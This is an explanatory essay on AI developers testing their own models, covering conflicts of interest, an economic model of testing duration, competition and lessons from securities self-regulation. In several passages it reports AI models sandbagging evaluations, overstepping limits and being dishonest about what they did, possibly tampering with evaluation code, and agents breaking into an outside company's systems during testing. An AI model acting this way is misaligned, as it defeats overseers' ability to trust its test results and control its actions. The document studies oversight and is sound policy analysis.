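# Safety testing of AI models by the companies that sell them: conflicts of interest and how to supervise them

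## Who tests AI models for safety, and what does it mean to delegate the job?

A safety evaluation examines what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or whether its safeguards work. The companies that develop the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run most of these evaluations on their own products and use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what restrictions. They therefore have a conflict of interest, because they gain from a favourable result, whether or not this distorts their judgment. Other industries have long had the same problem. Their regulators, the public authorities with legal power to set and enforce rules for an industry, have often used delegated evaluation, which means relying on the regulated firm or a private body to do the assessing.

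In December 2026 developers still do much of the testing of AI models in-house, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November. Outside organisations test some models before release, by invitation and on terms the developer largely sets. On 29 September executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House document promising to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) pointed out that the promise is voluntary. Legal duties are few and recent. The European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but does not require it, and the audits under Illinois law begin only in 2028. "Delegation" therefore slightly overstates what governments have done, since for the most part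 they have left testing with the developers rather than assigned it to them.

### One release, step by step

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model it had offered widely until then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, gives enough detail to follow the decision to release it.

OpenAI first chose which dangers to look for. Like its main rivals, it has a safety framework, a published policy on which risks it tests for, which results trigger safeguards and who decides. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement, which means skill at the research that produces better AI. For cyber, the company planned against three catastrophes, which it has listed publicly: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of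 critical infrastructure such as industrial control systems, and an intrusion into international finance with losses in the billions. It shared its three detailed biological scenarios only with selected third parties, since publication might help an attacker. Outsiders also cannot tell which risks the company considered and dropped.

OpenAI then ran some tests of its own and some from elsewhere. One of them, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI distrusted the result because the model might have seen these old flaws in its training data. On one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and succeeded by using a different one it recalled from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff.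 This was good practice, but it was entirely the developer's choice. Outsiders see an internal test's name, description and score, and must take its contents on trust. As Anthropic wrote in a post quoted in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Comparing companies' results is of limited help. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) notes that developers often test different things, and that even on a shared benchmark they may use different versions, tools or settings.

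The developer also decides how much effort goes into elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. In one trial, OpenAI's experts told Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser. They gave it web access and up to 64 subordinate agents, but no ideas of their own. After 29 hours it succeeded against a build that lacked some of the real product's protections, and after 12 more hours it had also broken the official release. A tester who stopped after one day would have recorded a failure. Readers of the card can see how long this trial ran, but nobody outside the company can say what a longer or better one would have found. Another difficulty is that Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without detection when its testers instructed it to.

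To interpret a score, someone has to compare it with a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cyber, the first of its models to do so. For AI self-improvement, it judged that Astra fell short of the lower "High" level. Part of the evidence was a test on 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research, which had taken its researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05% (32 of 41), below what the company calls an indicative threshold. Outsiders cannot rerun this test because they do not have the bugs.

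Outsiders with access to a model can still reach a different assessment from its developer's. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi reviewed the system card of GPT-6 Astra's November successor and noticed that OpenAI's biological tests showed little progress over the earlier model, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, reported large improvements. He suspects that the model recognized the tests and deliberately underperformed. This is a guess, and a difference in test design would also explain the gap. Whatever the reason, only OpenAI's assessment affected the release.

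OpenAI next had to decide whether its safeguards were sufficient. These included training the model to refuse dangerous requests, automatic monitors that block answers, and action against suspicious accounts. OpenAI's staff wrote an internal Safeguards Report, an internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on it, and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were good enough for public launch. OpenAI published a summary without the details that might help attackers. Four private firms had tried to get round the safeguards and found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own searches did find new methods, which it then countered.

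Last, the company wrote the report and continued to edit it. Six days after release, it added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It also removed a chart comparing models, saying this would reduce confusion. Later in the month, it corrected health benchmark results that a misconfigured test had produced. To OpenAI's credit, a change log lists all of these edits, but the report now differs slightly from the one the public had on launch day.

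OpenAI made the decision at every step, and outsiders always saw less than it did. Economists call this an information asymmetry. It matters here because OpenAI had a large financial stake in the outcome. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that by November, when OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. None of this shows that OpenAI misread its results. It had declared the Critical level itself, and in late September it held back an intermediate version, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model was not good enough at staying within the limits of its instructions. The company's internal process can evidently lead it to hold back a model, but outsiders cannot tell how often a close call ended in release instead.

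### Five arrangements

Five basic arrangements for checking products recur across industries. They differ in who does the testing, who pays for it, and who can stop a sale.

| Arrangement | Who tests | Who pays | Who can say no | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm certifies itself | The firm | The firm | The firm | Release of most advanced AI models |
| The firm's staff act for the regulator | Employees with the regulator's authorisation | The firm | The regulator, or the employees in its name | Parts of aircraft certification in the United States |
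| A hired outsider certifies | A private auditor or laboratory | Usually the firm | The outsider, by withholding its certificate | Audits of listed companies' accounts |
| An industry body polices its members | The body's own examiners | The members, through fees | The body, usually under a government agency | Securities brokers in the United States |
| The state tests | Public employees | Taxpayers, or the industry through a levy | The regulator | Federal meat inspection in the United States |

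The industry body in the table is a self-regulatory organization (SRO), which writes and enforces rules for its members. The industry funds and partly governs it.

Real systems mix these forms because checking involves several jobs. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes and splits each into developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. For radio equipment, private auditors collect and judge the security evidence, while public bodies assess only the auditors. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three jobs, although the American regulator leaves much of the detailed work to manufacturers' staff.

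The outsiders who test AI models today fit none of the five rows well, because they can test models but cannot block their release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates models' biological abilities, is a third-party evaluator, meaning an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety practices. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), it received access on 26 October and sent preliminary findings four days later. An early variant with one layer of protection switched off refused only 2.1% of requests for help in evading the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders, whereas earlier models had refused them all. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every one. The outside test improved the product by strengthening a second line of defence, since the variants with full production safeguards had refused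 every such request throughout. OpenAI was free to ignore the finding and launch anyway.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions both AISI and the private evaluator Apollo Research, but neither can veto a release.

### Why governments delegate

The usual first reason to delegate testing is expertise. Testing whether a model would help a novice make a pathogen requires virologists to write the questions and engineers who know how to get answers out of the model. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues observe in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that private companies hold much of this skill and much of the data. They add that a public body with enough money can build expertise over time, so the argument is stronger for the next two years than for the next twenty.

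Developers also have better access to the model. Good elicitation often means working repeatedly on one model, and before release only the developer has it. Companies guard unreleased models from competitors. They could give outside testers more access without handing over the model, by providing special research interfaces or letting them work on the company's own servers. Outsiders' access therefore depends largely on what a developer permits or the law requires.

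Speed also favors delegating the job. Agencies are cautious with public money and slow to build specialist teams, while developers work to launch dates. Dave Kasten of the evaluator Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. If a public office needed three months to test each model, it would either delay releases or report on products already on sale.

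A firm's trade secrets are safest if nobody else sees the model, but some tests of biological or nuclear risk draw on classified material that a private company cannot use freely. Thurnherr and colleagues prefer that the state develop those tests, alone or with contractors. They also note that developers stand to gain most from their models, which is a reason for developers to pay for evaluations but not necessarily to perform them. A levy on the industry can fund a public tester.

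Stein and colleagues, however, found that governments in their nine cases do more of the checking themselves where the information is sensitive, where a firm's claims are expensive to verify, where the risks are uncertain, and where third parties would suffer the harm. Advanced AI has all four features, so they want public bodies directly involved in tests that need deep access to a model, with private firms doing more of the routine work under public oversight. Their evidence is limited because they recorded who does what in each industry and assumed that a good match between task and tester makes for good oversight, without measuring whether the audits worked.

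The practical obstacle is the number of staff needed. Stein and colleagues estimated that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI, as it does for nuclear safety and the life sciences, though they describe this estimate as rough.

Developers have more computing power and time than their checkers, as well as more staff. One measured portion of OpenAI's automated search for ways round Astra's safeguards used an estimated 200,000 hours of processing on a standard AI chip, which would take a single chip nearly 23 years. NPR reported that OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test the same model, and that SecureBio received four, after cutting the scope of its work. According to the standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

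A public institute can do better than that and still struggle to keep pace with new models. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model of 2026 to break into. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, supplied without the public version's guardrails against cyberattacks, broke in on all 12 attempts, and that the fastest took under five and a half hours and cost about $50. AISI stressed that models can probably do more than such results show. So a state that does its own testing has to keep replacing its tests, and it needs staff for that even in months when no new model arrives.

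### The finished model and the model in training

Today, outsiders mostly test a finished or nearly finished model shortly before it goes on sale. The model they are testing is fairly well defined by then, though it can still change during testing. For example, SecureBio received updated candidates for the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the model went on sale. After release, anyone with an account can test the product again, at least with its public safeguards in place.

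A check before sale cannot catch harm that happens earlier. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. No customer was involved. OpenAI then tightened its controls on training and testing, and added more when it saw that Astra might reach the Critical level. It encrypted saved copies of Astra, used software to monitor all of the model's work, and required it to pass behavioural tests before employees could use it. It also restricted internal use at first and paused work that did not comply. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) again has a section on internal deployment, the company's own use of its models.

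Internal use of a model can also make later safety tests unreliable. Developers now use their models as programmers and research assistants. The GPT-6.2 card, in passages quoted by thezvi, describes how such a model might alter evaluation code or results, or mislead researchers about an experiment. If reviewers missed the alteration, the next model could pass a faulty test. An outside laboratory that received only the finished model would be unlikely to discover this. It would need months, rather than days, to examine the logs and discarded runs and question the staff who made the choices. Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators are to work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, is the first attempt to let outsiders investigate in this way.

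## Why would a profit-seeking developer test too little, even if it never lies?

A developer pays for every week of testing but would bear only part of the harm that testing prevents. If criminals use an AI model to attack a hospital's computers, for example, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on general-purpose AI, notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. A developer that reports every result truthfully may therefore still test less than the public would want.

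### When a developer stops testing

A small calculation shows how this happens. It is only an illustration, and its round numbers describe no real company.

Suppose a new AI model is dangerous with probability p. If it is, t weeks of testing will reveal the danger with probability 1 − exp(−kt), where k measures how quickly the tests work. Each week of delay costs the developer c. If the developer finds a danger, it cancels the launch, forfeiting a profit of B but avoiding a loss of L. L is what a dangerous release would cost the company through effects such as lawsuits and lost customers. The same release would cost society H in total, including L.

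The developer earns B if the model is safe, B − L if the model is dangerous and the tests missed it, and nothing if the tests caught it. Its expected profit is therefore

(1 − p)B + p exp(−kt)(B − L) − ct.

It should keep testing for as long as another week is worth more than it costs. After t weeks, testing finds dangers at a rate of pk exp(−kt) a week, and each finding is worth L − B. Setting the product of the two equal to c gives the developer's best stopping time:

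t = (1/k) ln( pk(L − B) / c ).

To get society's best stopping time, put H in place of L.

Let p = 0.05, k = 0.5, c = $10 million, B = $200 million, L = $1 billion and H = $20 billion. At the start, testing finds dangers at a rate of 2.5% a week. Each finding saves the developer $800 million, so testing is worth $20 million a week, twice what it costs. The value falls as testing continues, because fewer undiscovered dangers remain. After about 1.4 weeks, testing is worth only the $10 million a week it costs, so the developer stops, having caught half of dangerous models. Society would want about 7.8 weeks of testing, which would catch 98%.

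Testing for the extra 6.4 weeks would cost about $64 million in delay. It would cut the chance of a dangerous release from 2.5% to 0.1% and save society about $480 million on average. But the developer itself would expect to gain only about $19 million, so it declines to test longer.

| Change to the illustration | Weeks of testing | Dangerous models caught |
|---|---|---|
| None: the developer decides | 1.4 | 50% |
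| The developer's own loss doubles to $2 billion | 3.0 | 78% |
| The developer can fix a danger for free and still launch (B = 0) | 1.8 | 60% |
| The tests work four times as fast | 1.0 | 88% |
| Delay costs the developer $20 million a week | 0 | 0% |
| Society decides | 7.8 | 98% |

If L is below B, the developer does not test at all. It would profit from launching even a model that it knew to be dangerous, so no test result would change its decision. Because testing also costs money, the practical cut-off is higher than B. With these numbers, L has to exceed $600 million for even the first day of testing to be worth its cost.

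A government could try to close the gap with a fine. If a developer that releases a dangerous model is fined F with probability q, it expects to lose L + qF. It will test for as long as society wants if qF = H − L, which here is $19 billion. If the authorities fined only one dangerous release in ten, the fine would have to be $190 billion. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed in October to sell shares to the public, and most companies have far less. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so beyond that point a larger fine gives it no further reason to test.

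The illustration leaves out that real dangers vary in severity and that tests raise false alarms. A developer can also run some tests while it finishes other work, so the first weeks of testing may cost it almost nothing, and it can keep testing after launch. The developer's estimate of p matters more than any of these. If it sincerely believed the chance of danger was 2.5% rather than 5%, it would not test at all, so honest optimism can do as much harm as greed.

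The illustration also leaves out what users lose when a useful product arrives late. If those losses brought the total cost of delay to about $250 million a week, 1.4 weeks of testing would be best for society as well as for the developer. So anyone who thinks developers test too little must believe the possible harm is very large compared with the benefits that delay postpones.

### How bias enters without a false statement

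The developer in the illustration decides only when to stop testing. A real evaluation involves many more decisions, and the developer's interests can influence each of them without anyone saying anything false.

A developer chooses its own tests, and Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue in *The Watchtower Imperative* that developers design them to confirm that a product is ready to launch rather than to find as many failures as possible. They also describe how developers can miss failures unintentionally. The employees who attack a model to find its weaknesses are mostly adult technical professionals, and they test for the failures they can imagine. For example, a security researcher may recognize manipulation that a child would take for friendly conversation. Williams and Scurrell infer both points from past harms and other industries, and do not measure how AI companies choose their tests.

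Elicitation offers more room for bias, because nobody can prove that a tester tried hard enough. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) therefore recommends treating results as lower bounds on what a model can do, and leaving a margin of safety. A developer with a launch date has little reason to spend another week on tests that could make its product look more dangerous. In April 2025, The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had run some of its most demanding tests only on older models. In these tests, the developer fine-tunes a model, or trains it further on special data, to see how much dangerous skill it could acquire. OpenAI's safety report on a newer model, o3-mini, mentioned that the older GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning,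 but gave no such result for the newer models.

The same report said that OpenAI gave testers six months with GPT-4 in 2023 but only days with o3. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* quotes one current tester's objection: "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. That is possible. In the illustration, a developer whose tests worked four times as fast would stop sooner and catch far more. A shorter testing period therefore does not prove that the testing was worse. However, the testers also complained of insufficient resources and less thorough work, which automation would not explain.

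Testers can also examine a different version of a model from the one the company releases. OpenAI tested "checkpoints", versions saved partway through development, and then continued to change the model. A former technical employee called this bad practice, but OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final model.

Ambiguous results need interpretation, and people tend to look harder for mistakes in results they dislike. Suppose a dangerous model fails a noisy test 70% of the time. After each failure, its developers suspect a bug and rerun the test, stopping at the first pass or after three runs in total. The model will then pass about 66% of the time instead of 30%. Each rerun may have a sensible reason, and every sentence in the final report can be accurate. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic said in its share-sale filing that it regularly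 makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that it will correctly identify the capabilities it should restrict.

A developer can also change the threshold it compares the result to. It may have a good reason, such as discovering that a test was easier than it thought. But if it reviews its thresholds only when a model is about to cross one, it will find reasons to raise them and miss reasons to lower them.

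Finally, the developer decides what to publish. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) lists several legitimate reasons for keeping safety research private: it might help attackers or competitors, it might have national security implications, or the staff might not want to write a paper. These reasons make it hard for readers to tell whether a developer withheld a result because it was dangerous to publish or because it was embarrassing.

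### How competition raises the price of delay

In the illustration, doubling the cost of delay ends testing altogether. Competition raises that cost because a developer that waits can lose sales, and perhaps its lead, to a rival that does not. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in November that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and that even six weeks is therefore a substantial delay. Releases are frequent. NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* cites a count of 16 models from ten leading Chinese companies in September 2026, and puts the number from the main American developers at ten to twelve or more, including variants.

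Competition to launch first raises a developer's losses from delay more than it raises society's, because when a customer buys from the company that launched first, most of what the slower company loses goes to its rival. This widens the gap between how much testing a developer chooses to do and how much society would want.

Cuts to testing can also reinforce each other. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how one company might cut its spending on safety and evaluation to move faster, which gives its rivals a reason to cut theirs to keep up. In the extreme case, they cut so much that winning is barely worthwhile.

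*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how strong this pressure could be. In its economic model, three companies choose how much computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all three stand to gain. When the companies race, they get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months. A common limit on their research would stretch it to 69 months. Each company races partly because it ignores the danger it adds for others, but mainly because of the prize. Removing the contest for the prize first eliminates more than 90% of the difference in the probability of catastrophe between racing and the common limit in the main scenario, and 69% in a scenario with less danger. The contest's share falls to 65% and 44% when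 averaged over the order in which the two causes are removed.

These figures rest on assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the main scenario's 75% chance of catastrophe from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. The model holds safety effort fixed, so it cannot show how much a race would reduce testing. It does explain why one company's restraint achieves little: its rivals only partly match the slowdown. Gan points out that September's White House document provides for audits but sets no limit on speed, so each company gains as much from hurrying as before.

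Rival companies may slow down out of self-interest. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that can speed up or pause at any moment, where a disaster would end the profits of both. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only stable outcome of the kind the paper mainly studies. When the risk is high, both companies hold back, and at intermediate levels either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain if each company can hide its newest capabilities for a while, because a company that cheats can build a lead before its rival reacts. The result also depends on the companies being unable to escape the disaster, so a developer would have much less reason to slow down if a dangerous model mainly harmed strangers and left the developer in business.

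*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people who fell behind in a simplified race were more likely to choose unsafe development, and that they also responded to their opponent's last move. The game leaves out the boards, lawyers and regulators that influence a real company, but the finding suggests that the developers in second and third place may deserve the closest supervision.

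### Why a developer might test hard anyway

The illustration sets L at only $1 billion. The main counterargument is that L is much higher for a large AI company. Before Anthropic listed its shares in November, CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that the company was expected to be worth more than $1 trillion. If a scandal reduced that value by 1%, shareholders would lose more than $10 billion. With L at $10 billion and everything else unchanged, the developer would test for 6.4 weeks and catch 96% of dangerous models, nearly as many as society would want.

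A larger company has more to lose from a scandal, but it also has more to lose from a cancelled launch and from each week of delay. The stopping time depends on the ratio of L − B to c, so if all three losses were ten times larger, the company would still test for 1.4 weeks. Having more reputation to lose makes a company test longer only if that loss grows faster than the profits at stake.

Delaney and colleagues give reasons why a profit-seeking developer might do safety work. A good safety record should help a company hire talented people and attract customers, and safety work prepares it for regulation. Some of this work also improves the product. For instance, developers devised training on human ratings as a safety technique and found that it made chatbots more helpful.

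Amodei believes these pressures can spread from one company to another. In September, Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" that works against it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices won them over, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is one chief executive's recollection. thezvi raises a further doubt in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Candidates may praise safety practices because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give the other companies a false idea of what recruits care about.

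Customers can also push developers toward safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses a market in which one developer supplies a model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it in customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency will pay for a safer model. Competition among the agencies generally makes them spend more on safety than would maximize their joint profits, whereas competition among racing developers has the opposite effect. The developer may still invest too little because it does not receive the full value of its improvements. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, so the analysis applies to everyday errors that paying customers notice.

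Some companies have also acted against their short-term interests. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests of whether the model could evade oversight. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that the company probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns its researchers raised, which suggests that staff conviction matters too.

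The GPT-6.1 case is weaker evidence than it first appears, because a company that cared only about profit could easily have pulled the model too. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model overstepped its limits and was sometimes dishonest about what it had done. Paying users would notice and resent both. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, saying the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI also hoped to train new versions from the same base, so it did not lose its whole investment.

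It is also hard to tell whether investors rewarded Anthropic's recent delay as a sign of caution. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would start training its next model at least six weeks late to improve security and alignment, and its shares closed up 15.9%. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day because a major index was adding them. Investors also already knew of a similar delay, because Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, had disclosed one of more than a month and warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Tech Trenches adds that no outsider ever saw the original schedule. A company's reputation can benefit only from caution that outsiders can observe or are willing to believe in, and announcing caution can be an easier way to earn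 that credit than practising it.

Blame also spreads too widely. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any advanced AI could damage the whole industry and bring sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models had not caused it. Careful companies therefore bear part of the damage a careless rival causes. This gives them a reason to police each other, which is one argument for industry bodies, but the careless company still tests too little.

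Liability covers only harms that someone can trace to a particular model and prove in court, and a company that goes bankrupt stops paying. Delaney and colleagues left staff conviction out of their analysis partly because companies may become more profit-driven as the sums at stake grow. Since they wrote, Anthropic has sold shares to the public, and its managers now answer to many more investors.

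Some critics suspect that the companies also have commercial motives for warning about danger. Experts interviewed for the Associated Press article *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) said the companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own supervision at a time when they needed fresh capital. Even if the warnings are true, a company's willingness to talk about danger in general is therefore weak evidence of how hard it looks for danger in the product it is about to sell.

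### Evidence that would tell the two explanations apart

If reputation and liability are enough to make a developer test adequately, it should look for dangers to third parties about as carefully as it looks for faults that annoy its customers. Independent testers could check this by repeating a sample of its evaluations with more time. If they found that the developer had missed few of the faults that annoy customers but many dangers to third parties, the problem would be its incentives rather than a general lack of skill.

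Researchers could also compare a company's evaluations in months when a rival was about to launch with those in months when none was. They would need to measure the work done, including automated work, because the number of days alone is misleading. If the company did less testing whenever a rival was about to launch, that would support the view that competition reduces testing.

It would also help to know whether testers' mistakes tend to make models look safer or more dangerous than they are. Getting a model to show everything it can do is difficult, so even a disinterested tester will underestimate models' abilities more often than it overestimates them. A check for bias would therefore compare developers with outsiders who have the same access and time. If developers' mistakes made models look too safe more often than outsiders' mistakes did, and if developers reran failed tests more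 often than passed ones, bias would be the likely cause. If there were no such difference, the case for taking evaluations away from developers would be much weaker.

The most persuasive evidence in the developers' favour would be that they had repeatedly cancelled profitable launches because of dangers their customers would never have noticed. The companies keep any record of such cancellations internally, along with the abandoned test runs and earlier drafts of their thresholds.

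## When have industries policed themselves well, and when have they not?

Industries that police themselves have had mixed results. The head of the American nuclear regulator considers the industry's own inspectors more intrusive than his. Members of a safety programme run by American chemical makers seem to have had fewer accidents than comparable plants outside it, but to have polluted more. A government agency oversees the powerful private regulator of securities brokers, but that regulator's predecessor still overlooked serious misconduct by its members.

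### Why a members' body investigates too little

*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models a self-regulatory organization (SRO) that polices fraud by its members, such as brokers. The SRO chooses how often to investigate members and how heavily to punish those it catches, and the members then compete for customers. Because the SRO serves its members, it investigates less often than customers would want.

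Brokers who police themselves earn more by investigating rarely, even if all of them are honest. When investigations are rare, customers can trust only a broker who would lose a lot by being caught cheating, so they have to pay enough to leave the broker a generous profit. Competition cannot remove this profit, because customers would expect a cheaper broker to cheat.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose a broker can steal $100 from a customer. The SRO investigates with probability q, and a broker it catches forfeits both the $100 and the fee, w. Honesty pays if w is at least (1 − q)(w + 100), which means that

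w ≥ 100(1 − q)/q.

Suppose also that each investigation costs $400, which customers end up paying, and that the broker's service is worth $400 to a customer.

| Who sets the rate of investigation | Accounts investigated | Lowest fee that keeps brokers honest | Investigation cost per customer | Customer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1 in 2 | $100 | $200 | $300 |
| The SRO, with no government threat | 1 in 4 | $300 | $100 | $400 |
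| The SRO, with a government ready to take over | 1 in 3 | $200 | $133 | $333 |

Without outside supervision, the self-regulatory organization (SRO) investigates so rarely that brokers' fees and the cost of investigations together use up the whole value of the service. If it investigated any less, customers would leave.

In the last row, a government stands ready to investigate brokers itself, at a less efficient $470 a case. If it took over, it would investigate about 46% of accounts, and each customer would pay about $334 in total. The SRO can keep the government out by offering customers a slightly better deal, so it raises its own investigation rate to one in three accounts. The threat of government investigation saves each customer $67, even though the government never opens a case. DeMarzo and colleagues conclude more generally that the threat of government enforcement makes an SRO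 enforce just enough to pre-empt it.

*Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* tested these predictions in a laboratory experiment and confirmed them. Government oversight largely offset the market power that an SRO gave its members, even when the government was the less efficient enforcer. This supports the model's logic, but it cannot show that real governments make credible threats, because the experimenters built the threat into the game.

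An SRO can also weaken other forms of discipline. In a companion paper, *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*, DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007) found that an SRO's investigations can crowd out the penalties that customers impose by avoiding people with bad reputations, which benefits the SRO's members and harms customers.

Governments use self-regulatory organizations (SROs) anyway because insiders know the trade and can investigate more cheaply. Self-regulation also depends on the victims being customers, who can refuse to pay for a badly policed service. Bystanders injured by a product have no such leverage, so an SRO has even less reason to protect them than to protect customers.

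### Securities: a private regulator under a public one

American brokers policed themselves long before the government supervised them. *Kim v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority*, a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, traces the practice to a Philadelphia coffee house in 1790 and a New York agreement two years later. Since the 1930s, a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has overseen the industry's self-regulatory organizations (SROs).

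The largest of them today is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes rules for brokerage firms, inspects them and punishes violations. Shumaker's *FINRA Under Fire* (2026) describes a lawsuit's claim that FINRA is the only registered body of its kind and that membership is mandatory. FINRA gets most of its money from industry fees. Its board has more members from outside the industry than from within it. Carlton Fields' *FINRA's Sky Isn't Falling Just Yet* notes that no public official appoints the board and that FINRA relies entirely on its own funding.

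The SEC has extensive formal powers over FINRA. It can change or delete any FINRA rule and review FINRA's disciplinary decisions, after which the losing firm or broker can go to a federal appeals court. But according to a dissenting judge quoted in Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together*, the SEC does not control FINRA's investigations, prosecutions or initial rulings. Brokers complain that this gives FINRA too much freedom to punish, but it also allows FINRA to do nothing, which is the danger in DeMarzo and colleagues' model. If FINRA never opens a case, there is no decision to appeal, so the SEC can find neglected cases only by inspecting FINRA or investigating the market itself.

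FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), failed in this way. It owned the Nasdaq stock market and also policed the dealers who traded there. In 1994, the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in many leading Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The economists had far less access than the NASD, but they had price data and did not answer to the dealers. In 1996, the SEC reported that the NASD had known of signs of the practice for years without investigating properly, and that dealers had too much influence over how it regulated them. The NASD agreed to separate its regulators from the business of running the market and to spend an extra $100 million over five years on surveillance and enforcement.

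A different conflict arose in the 2000s, when the largest stock exchanges changed from member-owned organizations to for-profit companies. Each exchange is an SRO and must watch for manipulation on its market. A for-profit exchange earns money from the trading it is supposed to police, and a trader who dislikes its strictness can move to a competitor.

Many exchanges have dealt with part of this problem by paying FINRA to watch their markets. FINRA can combine data from several exchanges to detect a manipulator who spreads trades among them. Each exchange remains legally responsible for the work and can stop using FINRA. The New York Stock Exchange hired FINRA in 2010 and took some of the work back in 2016. Contracting out therefore moves surveillance away from the exchange's sales staff but does not make FINRA fully independent of the exchange.

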